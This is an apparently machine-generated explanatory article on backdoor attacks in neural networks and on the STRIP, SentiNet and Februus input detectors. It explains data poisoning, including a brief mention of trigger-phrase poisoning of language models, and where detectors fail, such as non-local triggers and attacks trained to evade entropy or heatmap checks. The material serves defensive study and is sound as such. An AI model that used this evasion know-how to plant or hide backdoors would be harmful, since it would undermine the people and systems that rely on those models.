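# Entropy-based and saliency-based backdoor detection, and why it fails on non-local triggers

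## Backdoors, triggers and the inspection of single inputs

A backdoor, which many papers call a trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a particular signal, the trigger. Otherwise the model works normally. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so several groups have built detectors that examine each input as it reaches the model. Entropy-based detectors disturb the input and measure how uncertain the model's predictions become. Saliency-based detectors look for the part of the input that drives the decision. Both work well against a sticker or a small square of pixels but can fail against a non-local trigger, which covers most or all of the image.

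### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. In the standard account, given in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, so a digit classifier that gives 0.97 to "8", 0.02 to "3" and almost nothing to the rest would answer "8".

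During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the labels of thousands of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error, known as the loss. The algorithm does not check the labels, so an attacker who can add mislabelled examples can teach the network an extra rule. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the loss of a poisoned network as a sum of two terms, one over the clean examples and one over the poisoned ones. When both terms are small, the network classifies clean images correctly and assigns images with the trigger to the target class, the label the attacker wants.

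Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They added stamped copies of some digits to the training set under false labels and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. The backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. On clean images, their error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, so a customer who tested them on clean digits would have found nothing wrong.

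The same method worked on a traffic-sign detector. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Any one of them made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the network's last layers to recognise Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean images and 61.6% of images with the trigger.

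Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give a second MNIST example in *STRIP*, the paper that introduced the best-known entropy-based detector. To create the backdoor, they stamped a small square on 600 digits, a little over 1% of the training set, and relabelled all of them 7. The model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly, compared with 98.62% for a model without the backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, was 99.86%.

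Attackers can succeed with a much smaller share of poisoned data. Guo and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition triggered by a pair of black-framed glasses. Poisoning about one image in 10,000 gave a success rate above 90%. A larger training set does not necessarily require more poisoned samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

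### What the defender has to work with

Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. This gives an attacker the chance to plant a backdoor and limits what the defender can use to detect it. In the setting of Gao and colleagues, the defender has the finished model and a small set of clean images. The defender has no triggered examples, because an attacker is unlikely to supply them, and does not know the trigger, which may have any shape, colour, size or position. Some recent work, such as *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, assumes even less access and allows the defender only to send inputs and read the outputs.

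Much of the research on backdoors is meant for defenders who train their own models and can search the training data for poisoned examples before using it. *SCR* (2026), a current method of this type, assumes full access to the training set and control over the training, neither of which the buyer of a finished model has.

A buyer can, however, scan the model itself before using it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme on such scans run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion starts from a suspect class and searches for a pattern that pushes other inputs into that class. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach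 in the programme's competitions, but it needs a lot of computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) proposes a scan that needs less computation, uses no data and is meant to identify the poisoned class as well as the poisoned model.

Even a perfect scan would leave the user with a choice between discarding a model that may have been expensive and trying to repair it. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The scan's result also applies only to the model as a whole, so someone who keeps using the model cannot tell which inputs are attacks.

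Inspecting inputs one at a time gets around the defender's main handicap, the lack of an image containing the trigger, because the attacker has to submit one to use the backdoor. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, compare such a detector to a firewall. They recommend it for people who use third-party models because the alternatives usually require training or retraining a network, which these users often lack the resources to do. The detector must examine every input, and do so quickly, since a self-driving car, for example, cannot wait long for a verdict on a road sign. Rejecting an input also leaves the backdoor in the model. Reese and colleagues therefore treat input filtering as one layer of defence among several, and suggest that a lightweight filter could pass suspicious samples to a slower method that repairs the model.

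Such a filter has a theoretical limit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) models backdoor detection as a game. The attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. The defender must then recognise the trigger when it arrives. Defence is possible at all because the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. But for polynomial-size circuits, which include practically any efficient program, the paper uses a cryptographic construction to show that no efficient defence exists. An efficient detector therefore cannot catch every backdoor, and has to assume something about the trigger or the model.

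### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 clean images and 100 triggered ones, none of which truly belongs to the target class. (Guo and colleagues leave that class out when they compute the attack success rate, because classifying its images correctly is not evidence that the trigger worked.) The model assigns 98 of the triggered images to the target class, so the attack success rate is 98%. A detector flags 10 of the clean images, for a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%, and misses 5 of the triggered images, for a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 5%. Some of those 5 may be harmless. Gao and colleagues found that most of the triggered images their own detector missed no longer fooled the model.

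Detectors of this kind produce a score, and the defender picks a threshold beyond which an input counts as suspicious. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. For the square trigger on MNIST, Gao and colleagues report a FAR of 0.75% at an FRR of 3%, and of 1.85% at an FRR of 1%. In practice, the defender can set the FRR with clean images alone, but cannot measure the FAR without triggered images, which the defender does not have. Published FARs come from researchers who have these images because they planted the backdoor themselves.

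Another measure, the AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 50%. The test set above contains 100,000 pairs of one clean and one triggered image, and a detector that ranks 99,000 of them correctly has an AUROC of 99%. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports an AUROC of 99.7% in one experiment, with more than 97% of triggered inputs caught and fewer than 1% of clean ones flagged. But a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss triggered inputs when the threshold is set to flag very few clean ones. If 50 unusual clean images get the most suspicious scores and the 100 triggered images come next, each triggered image outranks 950 of the 1,000 clean ones, so the AUROC is 95%. Yet a threshold that flags only 10 clean images catches none of the triggered ones.

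A low FRR can also be misleading, because real traffic rarely contains one attack for every ten clean inputs. In the table, the FRR stays at 1% and the FAR at 5%, and only the number of clean inputs changes.

| Clean inputs | Triggered inputs | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 95 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |

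At these error rates, most alarms are false when fewer than about one input in a hundred carries the trigger. In the last row, an operator would have to check more than a hundred alarms to find one attack.

Network defenders have long known about this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false alarm rate is the main limit on an intrusion detector. In an example from a University of Texas lecture, 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is right 90% of the time, so about 92% of its alarms are false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that machine learning had improved false alarm rates only slightly. How much this matters for backdoors depends on what follows an alarm. A photo service can ask for another picture, but a car that brakes at every false alarm is dangerous.

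### Two questions about an input

Two detectors are central to this subject. STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when the input is heavily disturbed by mixing it with other images. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for one small region that controls the prediction, then tests whether that region also controls the prediction on other images.

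Both methods were originally designed for input-agnostic triggers, which are fixed triggers that work on any input. These are convenient for an attacker, who can reuse one sticker or pair of glasses. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a trigger working on any image has to outweigh the rest of the image, so it will probably also outweigh whatever the defender adds. Chou and colleagues similarly reasoned that a trigger that controls the model's prediction for one image will also control it for others, while an ordinary object of the same size usually will not.

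Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet for attacks that are both "universal", meaning they work on any image, and "localized", which they define as confined to a small contiguous portion of the image. STRIP doesn't limit the size of the trigger, but the trigger must still determine the model's prediction after the mixing.

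## How the entropy test works

STRIP's name comes from "strong intentional perturbation". For each input, the procedure of Gao and colleagues has six steps:

1. Make N copies of the input.
2. Draw N clean images at random from a held-out set and blend one into each copy.
3. Run the model on every blended copy, and on the original input to get its ordinary prediction.
4. Compute the entropy of the model's class probabilities for each copy.
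5. Average the N entropies.
6. Flag the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

The test needs the full list of class probabilities, because entropy can't be computed from the predicted label alone. The defender doesn't need the true labels of the input or the clean images, or access to the network's internals.

### Blending the copies

Gao and colleagues blend images with addWeighted, a function in the image-processing library OpenCV. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the function multiplies the first image by a weight α and the second by a weight β, then adds the results and a constant γ. The sum is "saturated", so any value above the maximum brightness (255 in an ordinary 8-bit image) is reduced to that maximum.

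The STRIP paper does not give the weights, although they can determine whether a trigger survives. Suppose γ is zero and both weights are 0.5. A white trigger pixel, with a value of 255, becomes 128 where the clean image is black and 228 where the clean image has a value of 200. If both weights are 1, the white pixel always stays at 255 because higher values are capped, while a black trigger pixel takes the clean image's value and disappears. A white sticker would therefore survive full-strength addition better than a black one. The *input_filtering* module in TrojanZoo, an open-source library of backdoor attacks and defences, has an adjustable blend strength with a default of 0.5.

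### From probabilities to a score

Let pₙ(i) be the probability that the model gives to class i for the nth blended copy. The Shannon entropy of that copy's prediction, in bits, is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ pₙ(i) log₂ pₙ(i)

and STRIP's score for the whole input is the average over the copies:

H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ

If a model with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine, the entropy is about 0.11 bits, with 0.014 from the top class and 0.098 from the other nine together. An even split between two classes gives exactly 1 bit. The maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, when all ten classes have a probability of 0.1.

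Blending a ship or a truck into a clean photograph of a dog should produce an ambiguous image and a high-entropy prediction. If the photograph carries a trigger that still works after blending, the model should give nearly all the probability to the target class in every copy, so the average entropy should be close to zero.

### Confidence is not agreement

Gao and colleagues explain that their test can detect a trigger because blended copies of a triggered input all receive the same label. In their example, a clean handwritten 8 receives different labels when they blend copies of it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. With the square trigger in the corner, the same 8 receives the label 7 every time. They repeated this with 1,000 blended digits for each of several inputs, and the labels varied for the clean inputs but stayed constant for the triggered ones.

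The formula computes the entropy of each copy's prediction separately and does not compare the copies. The score is therefore low whenever the model is confident about each copy, even if it assigns the copies to different classes. If a model always gives some class a probability of 1, every copy has zero entropy, and the score is zero for all inputs, clean or triggered.

A score that does respond to the labels is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Average the probabilities first, to get q(i) = (1/N) Σₙ pₙ(i), and then compute the entropy of q. Because q is an average of the pₙ, its entropy equals −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙ(i) log₂ q(i). Subtracting STRIP's score from this gives

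H(q) − H = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙ(i) log₂ [pₙ(i) / q(i)]

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the copies' predictions disagree. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each copy's prediction from the average prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the copies have identical class probabilities. STRIP's score does not include this term.

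The table shows both scores for a ten-class model. "Confident" means 0.99 on one class and the rest shared equally.

| Predictions on the blended copies | Average entropy (STRIP) | Disagreement | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confident in the same class | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Half confident in one class, half in another | 0.11 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Confident, spread evenly over all ten classes | 0.11 | 3.21 | 3.32 |
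| 82 of 100 confident in one class, two in each of the others | 0.11 | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| All split evenly between the same two classes | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.28 bits, which is typical of the CIFAR-10 tests below, STRIP would flag the inputs in the first four rows and pass the one in the last. It would flag the third even though, under the label-based explanation, that kind of behaviour is a sign of a clean input.

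Averaging the probabilities first can sometimes make detection worse. In the fourth row, a trigger might have survived in 82 copies and failed in the other 18. STRIP's score stays low, so the input is flagged, but the other score rises above 1 bit, so the input could pass as clean. How often that happens depends on the threshold for the other score, which would also be higher because clean inputs would score higher too.

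STRIP works because blending usually makes a model both less confident and less consistent. Its score measures the loss of confidence, which usually accompanies a change in labels. On the MNIST digits, however, the labels for blended clean images vary even though the network often remains confident. The average entropy is only about 0.2 bits, roughly what it would be if the model gave 98% probability to one class and split the rest among the others.

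Later papers do not always describe the same score. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) reports that its attack resists STRIP, but it describes the measure as the entropy of the average prediction. That entropy is always at least as high as STRIP's score, so if the experiments followed this description, their entropies are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

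### Setting the threshold with clean images

To set the threshold, Gao and colleagues run the test on a set of clean inputs, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assume the scores are normally distributed. The defender chooses an acceptable false rejection rate, such as 1%, and sets the threshold so that that share of the distribution falls below it.

For a CIFAR-10 model with a small trigger that the paper labels "trigger b", the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the cutoff here is 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27. The published threshold is 0.28, and rounding of the mean and standard deviation can account for the difference. If the remaining probability is shared equally among the other classes, a score of 0.28 corresponds to about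 97% confidence in one class, and the average clean score corresponds to about 87%.

Assuming a normal distribution lets the defender estimate a threshold for rare, low scores from a small sample. With 100 clean images, the lowest 1% is a single score, so a threshold based on it alone could change a lot with a different sample. The mean and standard deviation use all 100 scores and vary much less between samples.

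The FRR is only as accurate as the assumed shape of the distribution. By Cantelli's inequality, a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but a different shape could put as much as 16% of clean inputs below 0.28. This is an extreme case, and the clean scores that Gao and colleagues plot do look roughly normal. But entropy cannot be negative, and a normal distribution has no lower limit. For the MNIST model with the square trigger, where the mean is 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, about 0.4% of the fitted curve lies below zero. A defender who asked for an FRR of 0.1% would get a negative threshold, and the detector would never flag anything. Gao and colleagues met this problem and left out the strictest setting for that model.

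Other researchers avoid the assumption by reading the threshold from the clean scores. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that label every pixel of an image, sets the threshold at the percentile of the clean entropies that matches the chosen false positive rate. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip*, part of a widely used benchmark, records the smallest and largest clean entropies and flags any input outside that range. If the clean set has 100 images, about 2% of new clean inputs from the same source will fall outside the range by chance. Because the range has an upper limit, this version also flags inputs the model is unusually uncertain about, which the original test never does.

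The clean scores alone can also expose a backdoor. Gao and colleagues trained a model to defeat their test by giving triggered inputs about the same entropy as clean ones. The attack still succeeded on 99.95% of triggered images, but the clean inputs scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum for ten classes, and their distribution was no longer normal. A defender who looked at those scores before using the model would have had reason to reject it. This check works only if the attack visibly changes the clean scores, and the experiment tested only one way of hiding the difference between clean and triggered entropy.

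### The original results

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horses and ships, and GTSRB has nearly 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On MNIST, one trigger was a square of nine pixels, about 1% of the image, and the other was a heart scaled to the size of the whole image. On CIFAR-10 they used the small trigger b and a larger trigger c, and on GTSRB only trigger b. The attack success rate was 100% for every trigger except the square, which fell just short.

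For each combination they scored 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, blending each with 100 clean images. The table gives entropies in bits.

| Images and trigger | Mean clean entropy | Standard deviation | Threshold at 1% FRR | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.1% | 1.85% | not given |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
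| CIFAR-10, trigger b | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger c | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, trigger b | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the photographs, the two groups did not overlap at all. With trigger b on CIFAR-10, the lowest score of any clean input was 0.029 bits, and the highest score of any triggered input was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit. With trigger c, the corresponding figures were 0.092 and 0.005. Any threshold in the gap would have separated the 4,000 inputs perfectly. (No misses among 2,000 triggered inputs still leaves room for a true FAR of up to about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level.)

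Detection was harder on the digit images. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR for the square trigger was 1.85%, or 37 missed images out of 2,000. This contradicts the paper's statement that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%. The paper compares STRIP with other detectors using an average FAR of 0.46%, which obscures the higher rate for this trigger.

The low entropy of clean digits probably explains the difference. The model stays fairly confident on two overlapping digits, so the threshold has to be very low, at 0.026 bits. To fall below it, a triggered input needs an average confidence of about 99.8%. Even if 99 of the 100 copies had zero entropy, one copy with 2.6 bits would raise the average to the threshold. On CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 0.28 bits, the model could be split evenly between two classes on as many as 28 copies before a triggered input escaped detection.

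### How many copies

Making a hundred extra predictions for every input would take a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues varied the number of copies, N, from 2 to 100 on the traffic signs, using a 20-layer network. With about ten copies, every triggered input already had lower entropy than every clean one.

A defender without triggered inputs cannot choose N that way. The paper suggests raising N until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much. The scores vary partly because the inputs differ and partly because each input is combined with a random set of clean images. The variance from the second source is proportional to 1/N, so once the standard deviation levels off, more copies would barely steady the scores. On the traffic signs, this method also gave N = 10.

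On a free Google graphics processor, blending ten copies took 0.1 milliseconds and the extra predictions took 6.025 milliseconds. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, so the check took about 1.3 times as long. The delay is small because the processor handles the copies as a batch. Computation still rises about elevenfold, which matters more for a large model or a busy service.

Default settings differ between software packages. TrojanZoo uses 64 copies and a false positive rate of 5%, while Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* uses 20 copies and a rate of 1%. Two papers that report results for "STRIP" may therefore have run noticeably different tests.

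### Conditions for the test to work

**The trigger must survive blending.** *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which extends STRIP to text and sound, states that disturbing the input makes no difference "as long as the trigger is preserved". Whether it is preserved depends on the trigger and on the blend. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a rival detector, reports much weaker results for STRIP than the original paper. STRIP caught 96.32% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, but 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. The paper attributes the weaker results to blending, which mixes the trigger with other pixels and can leave a triggered input with about the same entropy as a clean one.

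For the test to detect a trigger, the trigger must work on almost any image, because each blended copy contains parts of an image from another class that the trigger also has to override. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against triggers that work only on certain source classes.

**The model must be very confident about triggered copies.** The test can miss a trigger even when the model predicts the target class for every copy, if that class gets only 60% of the probability each time. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested STRIP on models trained to perform equally well on different groups within the data. This training requires strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training examples. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. The paper suggests that the regularisation made the models' outputs unconfident, so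 entropy was high for both clean and triggered inputs.

The test requires the model to become uncertain about blended copies of clean inputs. When it does not, as in the MNIST results, the gap between the entropies of clean and triggered inputs is small. The quality of the model also matters. With trigger c on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues measured a FAR of 0.6% at an FRR of 1% on a shallow network that classified only about 70% of clean images correctly, compared with a FAR of 0% on their deeper network.

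The defender sets the threshold using clean images, which must resemble the inputs the model will receive. If those images were road signs photographed by day and the car then drives at night, the entropies of clean inputs may shift. If they fall, the test would raise more false alarms than the defender planned for. If the entropies of all inputs rise, triggered inputs could land above the threshold and go undetected.

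## How saliency detectors search for a controlling region

STRIP perturbs the whole image without locating the trigger. SentiNet, the detector of Chou and colleagues, first finds a region to test, using a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a method developed to explain the decisions of image classifiers.

### Grad-CAM

The early layers of most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they scan the image for small visual features. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. One map might have high values wherever the image contains fur, another wherever it contains lettering. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer, whose features are complex enough to represent parts of objects. This layer also records roughly where those parts are, while later layers usually do not.

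The method is easiest to derive for a network that averages each feature map and then computes a class's score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in the grid, and wₖ the weight of map k for the class. The score is

y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)]

The sum in square brackets is one cell's contribution to the score before division by Z, so a grid of these sums shows which cells raised the score and which lowered it.

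Many networks have more complicated layers after the last convolution, and so have no fixed weights wₖ. Selvaraju and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which the class's score (before softmax) rises as that cell's value increases. Averaging over all the cells gives one weight per feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

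L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

In the simple network, every gradient for map k equals wₖ/Z, so Grad-CAM reproduces the exact positive contributions up to a constant factor. In other networks, Grad-CAM only approximates these contributions, because the gradients differ from cell to cell and describe only small changes.

Suppose a grid has four cells and two feature maps, and the network has classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The first map responds to yellow squares and has the values 0, 0, 0 and 8. The second responds to the lettering on stop signs and has the values 5, 4, 3 and 1. For the class "speed limit", the first map has a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of −0.2, so the weighted sums are −1.0, −0.8, −0.6 and 3.8. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they probably belong to other classes, as the lettering does here. Only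 the cell with the sticker then remains on the heatmap. They found that without this step, the heatmap sometimes covered more than the intended object.

The heatmap is coarse because it has only as many cells as the feature maps. In VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the last convolutional layer has a 14 × 14 grid for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels. Enlarging the heatmap to the size of the image smooths it but adds no detail. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that heatmaps from them were much worse at distinguishing classes.

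"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects by keeping every heatmap cell above 15% of the maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected region. With VGG-16, the box or the label was wrong for 56.5% of the test images. The network had misclassified 30.4% of the images, so the remaining errors came from the box. The rival methods tested on the same network did worse. Finding the full outline of an object is harder than finding enough of a trigger to make it work in other images.

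### From the heatmap to a decision

A heatmap for the predicted class can include more than the trigger. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a face-recognition network had a backdoor triggered by a small square, and the heatmap covered both the square and the person's face. SentiNet therefore searches the image for other classes. It divides the image into segments with selective search, an algorithm that groups pixels by patterns and edges, and runs the model on each segment. It then keeps the most confident predictions other than the original one. Chou and colleagues kept two, because images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, contain about 1.5 classes on average.

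Next, SentiNet computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the original prediction and for each of the other classes. It turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum, as Selvaraju and colleagues did. This cutoff is low enough that a mask can include areas outside the trigger. If the lettering in the stop-sign example had a weight of 0.2 instead of −0.2, the four cells would have the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 4.2. The cutoff would be 0.63, and two cells with no sticker would stay in the mask. SentiNet then subtracts the other classes' masks from the original mask, which should remove the face and leave the square. It also keeps the unsubtracted mask as a candidate.

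SentiNet cuts the pixels under each mask out of the suspect image and pastes them onto a set of clean images, 100 in most of the tests. It then counts how many of these images the model now gives the same label as the suspect image.

A trigger should change the model's prediction on most of the clean images it is pasted onto, but a large enough ordinary object can do the same. If the mask contains a whole dog and SentiNet pastes it over photographs of cats, the model will often classify the results as "dog", which is correct. To distinguish this from an attack, SentiNet also pastes in filler of the same shape that should be meaningless to the model, such as random noise, and records the model's average confidence. Confidence stays high when the patch of noise is small, because most of each photograph remains visible, and falls when the patch is large enough to hide the photograph's subject.

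| Region cut from the suspect image | Clean images that take its label | Confidence with the filler |
|---|---|---|
| Small ordinary object | Few | High |
| Large ordinary object | Many | Low |
| Small trigger | Many | High |

The filler measures how much a region's size alone disrupts the model. An input is suspicious only if its region hijacks the model's predictions on many images and the filler disrupts few. For the same reason, the test works poorly on very large or partly transparent objects, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge.

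The filler must be meaningless to the model. SentiNet records the model's confidence in its prediction but not whether the prediction is correct, so a model trained to recognise the filler could distort the measurement. Chou and colleagues point out that the defender can choose the filler after receiving the model and test whether the model reacts to it.

SentiNet plots a few hundred clean inputs on a graph, with the two measurements as its axes. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the highest point in each and fits a curve through these points. It then flags any new input that lies beyond the curve by more than a set distance, which it estimates from the clean inputs that fall outside the curve. This avoids setting a separate cutoff for each measurement, which would leave the defender with no obvious way to weigh the two. Like STRIP, SentiNet needs no triggered examples to set its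 threshold.

### SentiNet's results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two networks with backdoors and one without. The first was the face-recognition network, which attackers had modified after training to respond to a coloured square in the bottom right corner. The second was the traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues, with a yellow flower as the trigger. They attacked the third, an ordinary VGG-16, with an adversarial patch, a printed or digital image designed to exploit weaknesses that the network already has. The patch covered about a quarter of the picture and made the network output "toaster".

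| Attack | Attacks that fooled the model | Attacks detected | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, square | 368 of 400 | 365 of 368 | 1 of 400 |
| Road signs, flower | 134 of 145 | 114 of 134 | 19 of 145 |
| ImageNet, one patch | 338 of 400 | 333 of 338 | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 369 of 400 | 368 of 369 | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, printed patch on video | 541 of 541 | 93.7% | 9.8% of 610 |

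The face-recognition results hardly depended on the filler. With a checkerboard instead of random noise, SentiNet flagged two clean images instead of one.

The road-sign result is much weaker, with a FAR of 15% and an FRR of 13%. Chou and colleagues suspect that the heatmap's resolution is the cause. The heatmap comes from a layer with a 12 × 12 grid in this network, compared with 16 × 16 in the face-recognition network. Larger cells bring more of the surrounding sign into the mask, which affects both measurements. The paper highlights an average detection rate of 96.22% and an average pass rate for clean inputs of 95.36%. These averages make this problem less visible because they cover five tests, two of which are the face-recognition test with different fillers.

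For the video test, Chou and colleagues filmed a banana alone and next to a printed patch. SentiNet made mistakes on individual frames, but a majority vote over every ten frames gave the right answer throughout both videos.

In the test with two patches, Grad-CAM marked both as separate regions, and SentiNet's masks covered substantial parts of both in 97.4% of cases. Using two distinct regions is therefore not enough to defeat the search, because the heatmap can have several peaks and SentiNet pastes everything under the mask at once. Chou and colleagues still list separated patches among the attacks that might be difficult for SentiNet. Their test was fairly easy because one patch alone already fooled the model on 338 of 400 images, so finding either of the two would often have been enough. A non-local trigger has no compact region, or small set of regions, that the defender could cut out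 and that would still work on another image.

Chou and colleagues also tried to hide a patch from the heatmap, but changes confined to the patch could shift the heatmap only near it. When they designed patches to fool the model and stay off the heatmap, the two goals conflicted, and the best compromise achieved both only about 10% of the time. For a local attack on an ordinary network, then, much of what makes the patch effective also makes it visible to Grad-CAM.

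The main practical drawback is speed. SentiNet took about 2.5 seconds per image, including about two seconds for selective search. Chou and colleagues consider this acceptable for face recognition but possibly too slow for driving. Neural networks can segment an image in as little as 0.02 seconds, but an attacker may be able to manipulate their output, so Chou and colleagues kept selective search.

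### Removing the region instead of testing it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the same kind of heatmap to repair the image instead of rejecting it, since a car that has flagged a road sign still has to decide what to do. Februus computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class, replaces the most influential region with a plain box, and fills the box with a plausible reconstruction of what was behind it. The model then classifies the repaired image. Februus repairs every input this way, without deciding whether it is an attack.

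Doan and colleagues reconstruct the region because deleting it alone lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. They use a generative adversarial network, in which one network fills the gap and others are trained to distinguish the result from a real photograph. One of these takes the whole image as input, and another takes only the filled area. The defender trains the networks on unlabelled images, placing grey boxes of random sizes at random positions because the trigger's location is not known in advance.

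The defender must also decide how much of the heatmap to remove. Doan and colleagues choose the largest region that Februus can remove and restore while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out images below 2%. This limit serves the same purpose as the false rejection rate in other detectors, since it sets how much the defense may degrade performance on clean inputs.

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it note, a flag on a shirt and a facial tattoo. Without Februus, the attack success rate was 100% on all four datasets.

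| Images | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on clean images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | 90.79% → 90.18% |
| German signs | 0% | 96.78% → 95.13% |
| Belgian signs | 0.12% | 97.04% → 95.60% |
| Faces | 0% | 91.86% → 91.79% |

Against Februus, a trigger made of several pieces, such as two separate flags, also succeeded only 0.32% of the time. Large triggers mainly hurt the reconstruction, because they left less of the original image to guide the repair. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German road sign, the attack succeeded 1.93% of the time, but the model classified only 80.61% of the repaired images correctly. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than about 14% of the image.

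Unlike SentiNet, Februus does not require the trigger to work on other images. This helps with triggers that work only on certain source classes, which Gao and colleagues expect both STRIP and SentiNet to miss. Against such a trigger on the face data, Februus reduced the attack success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

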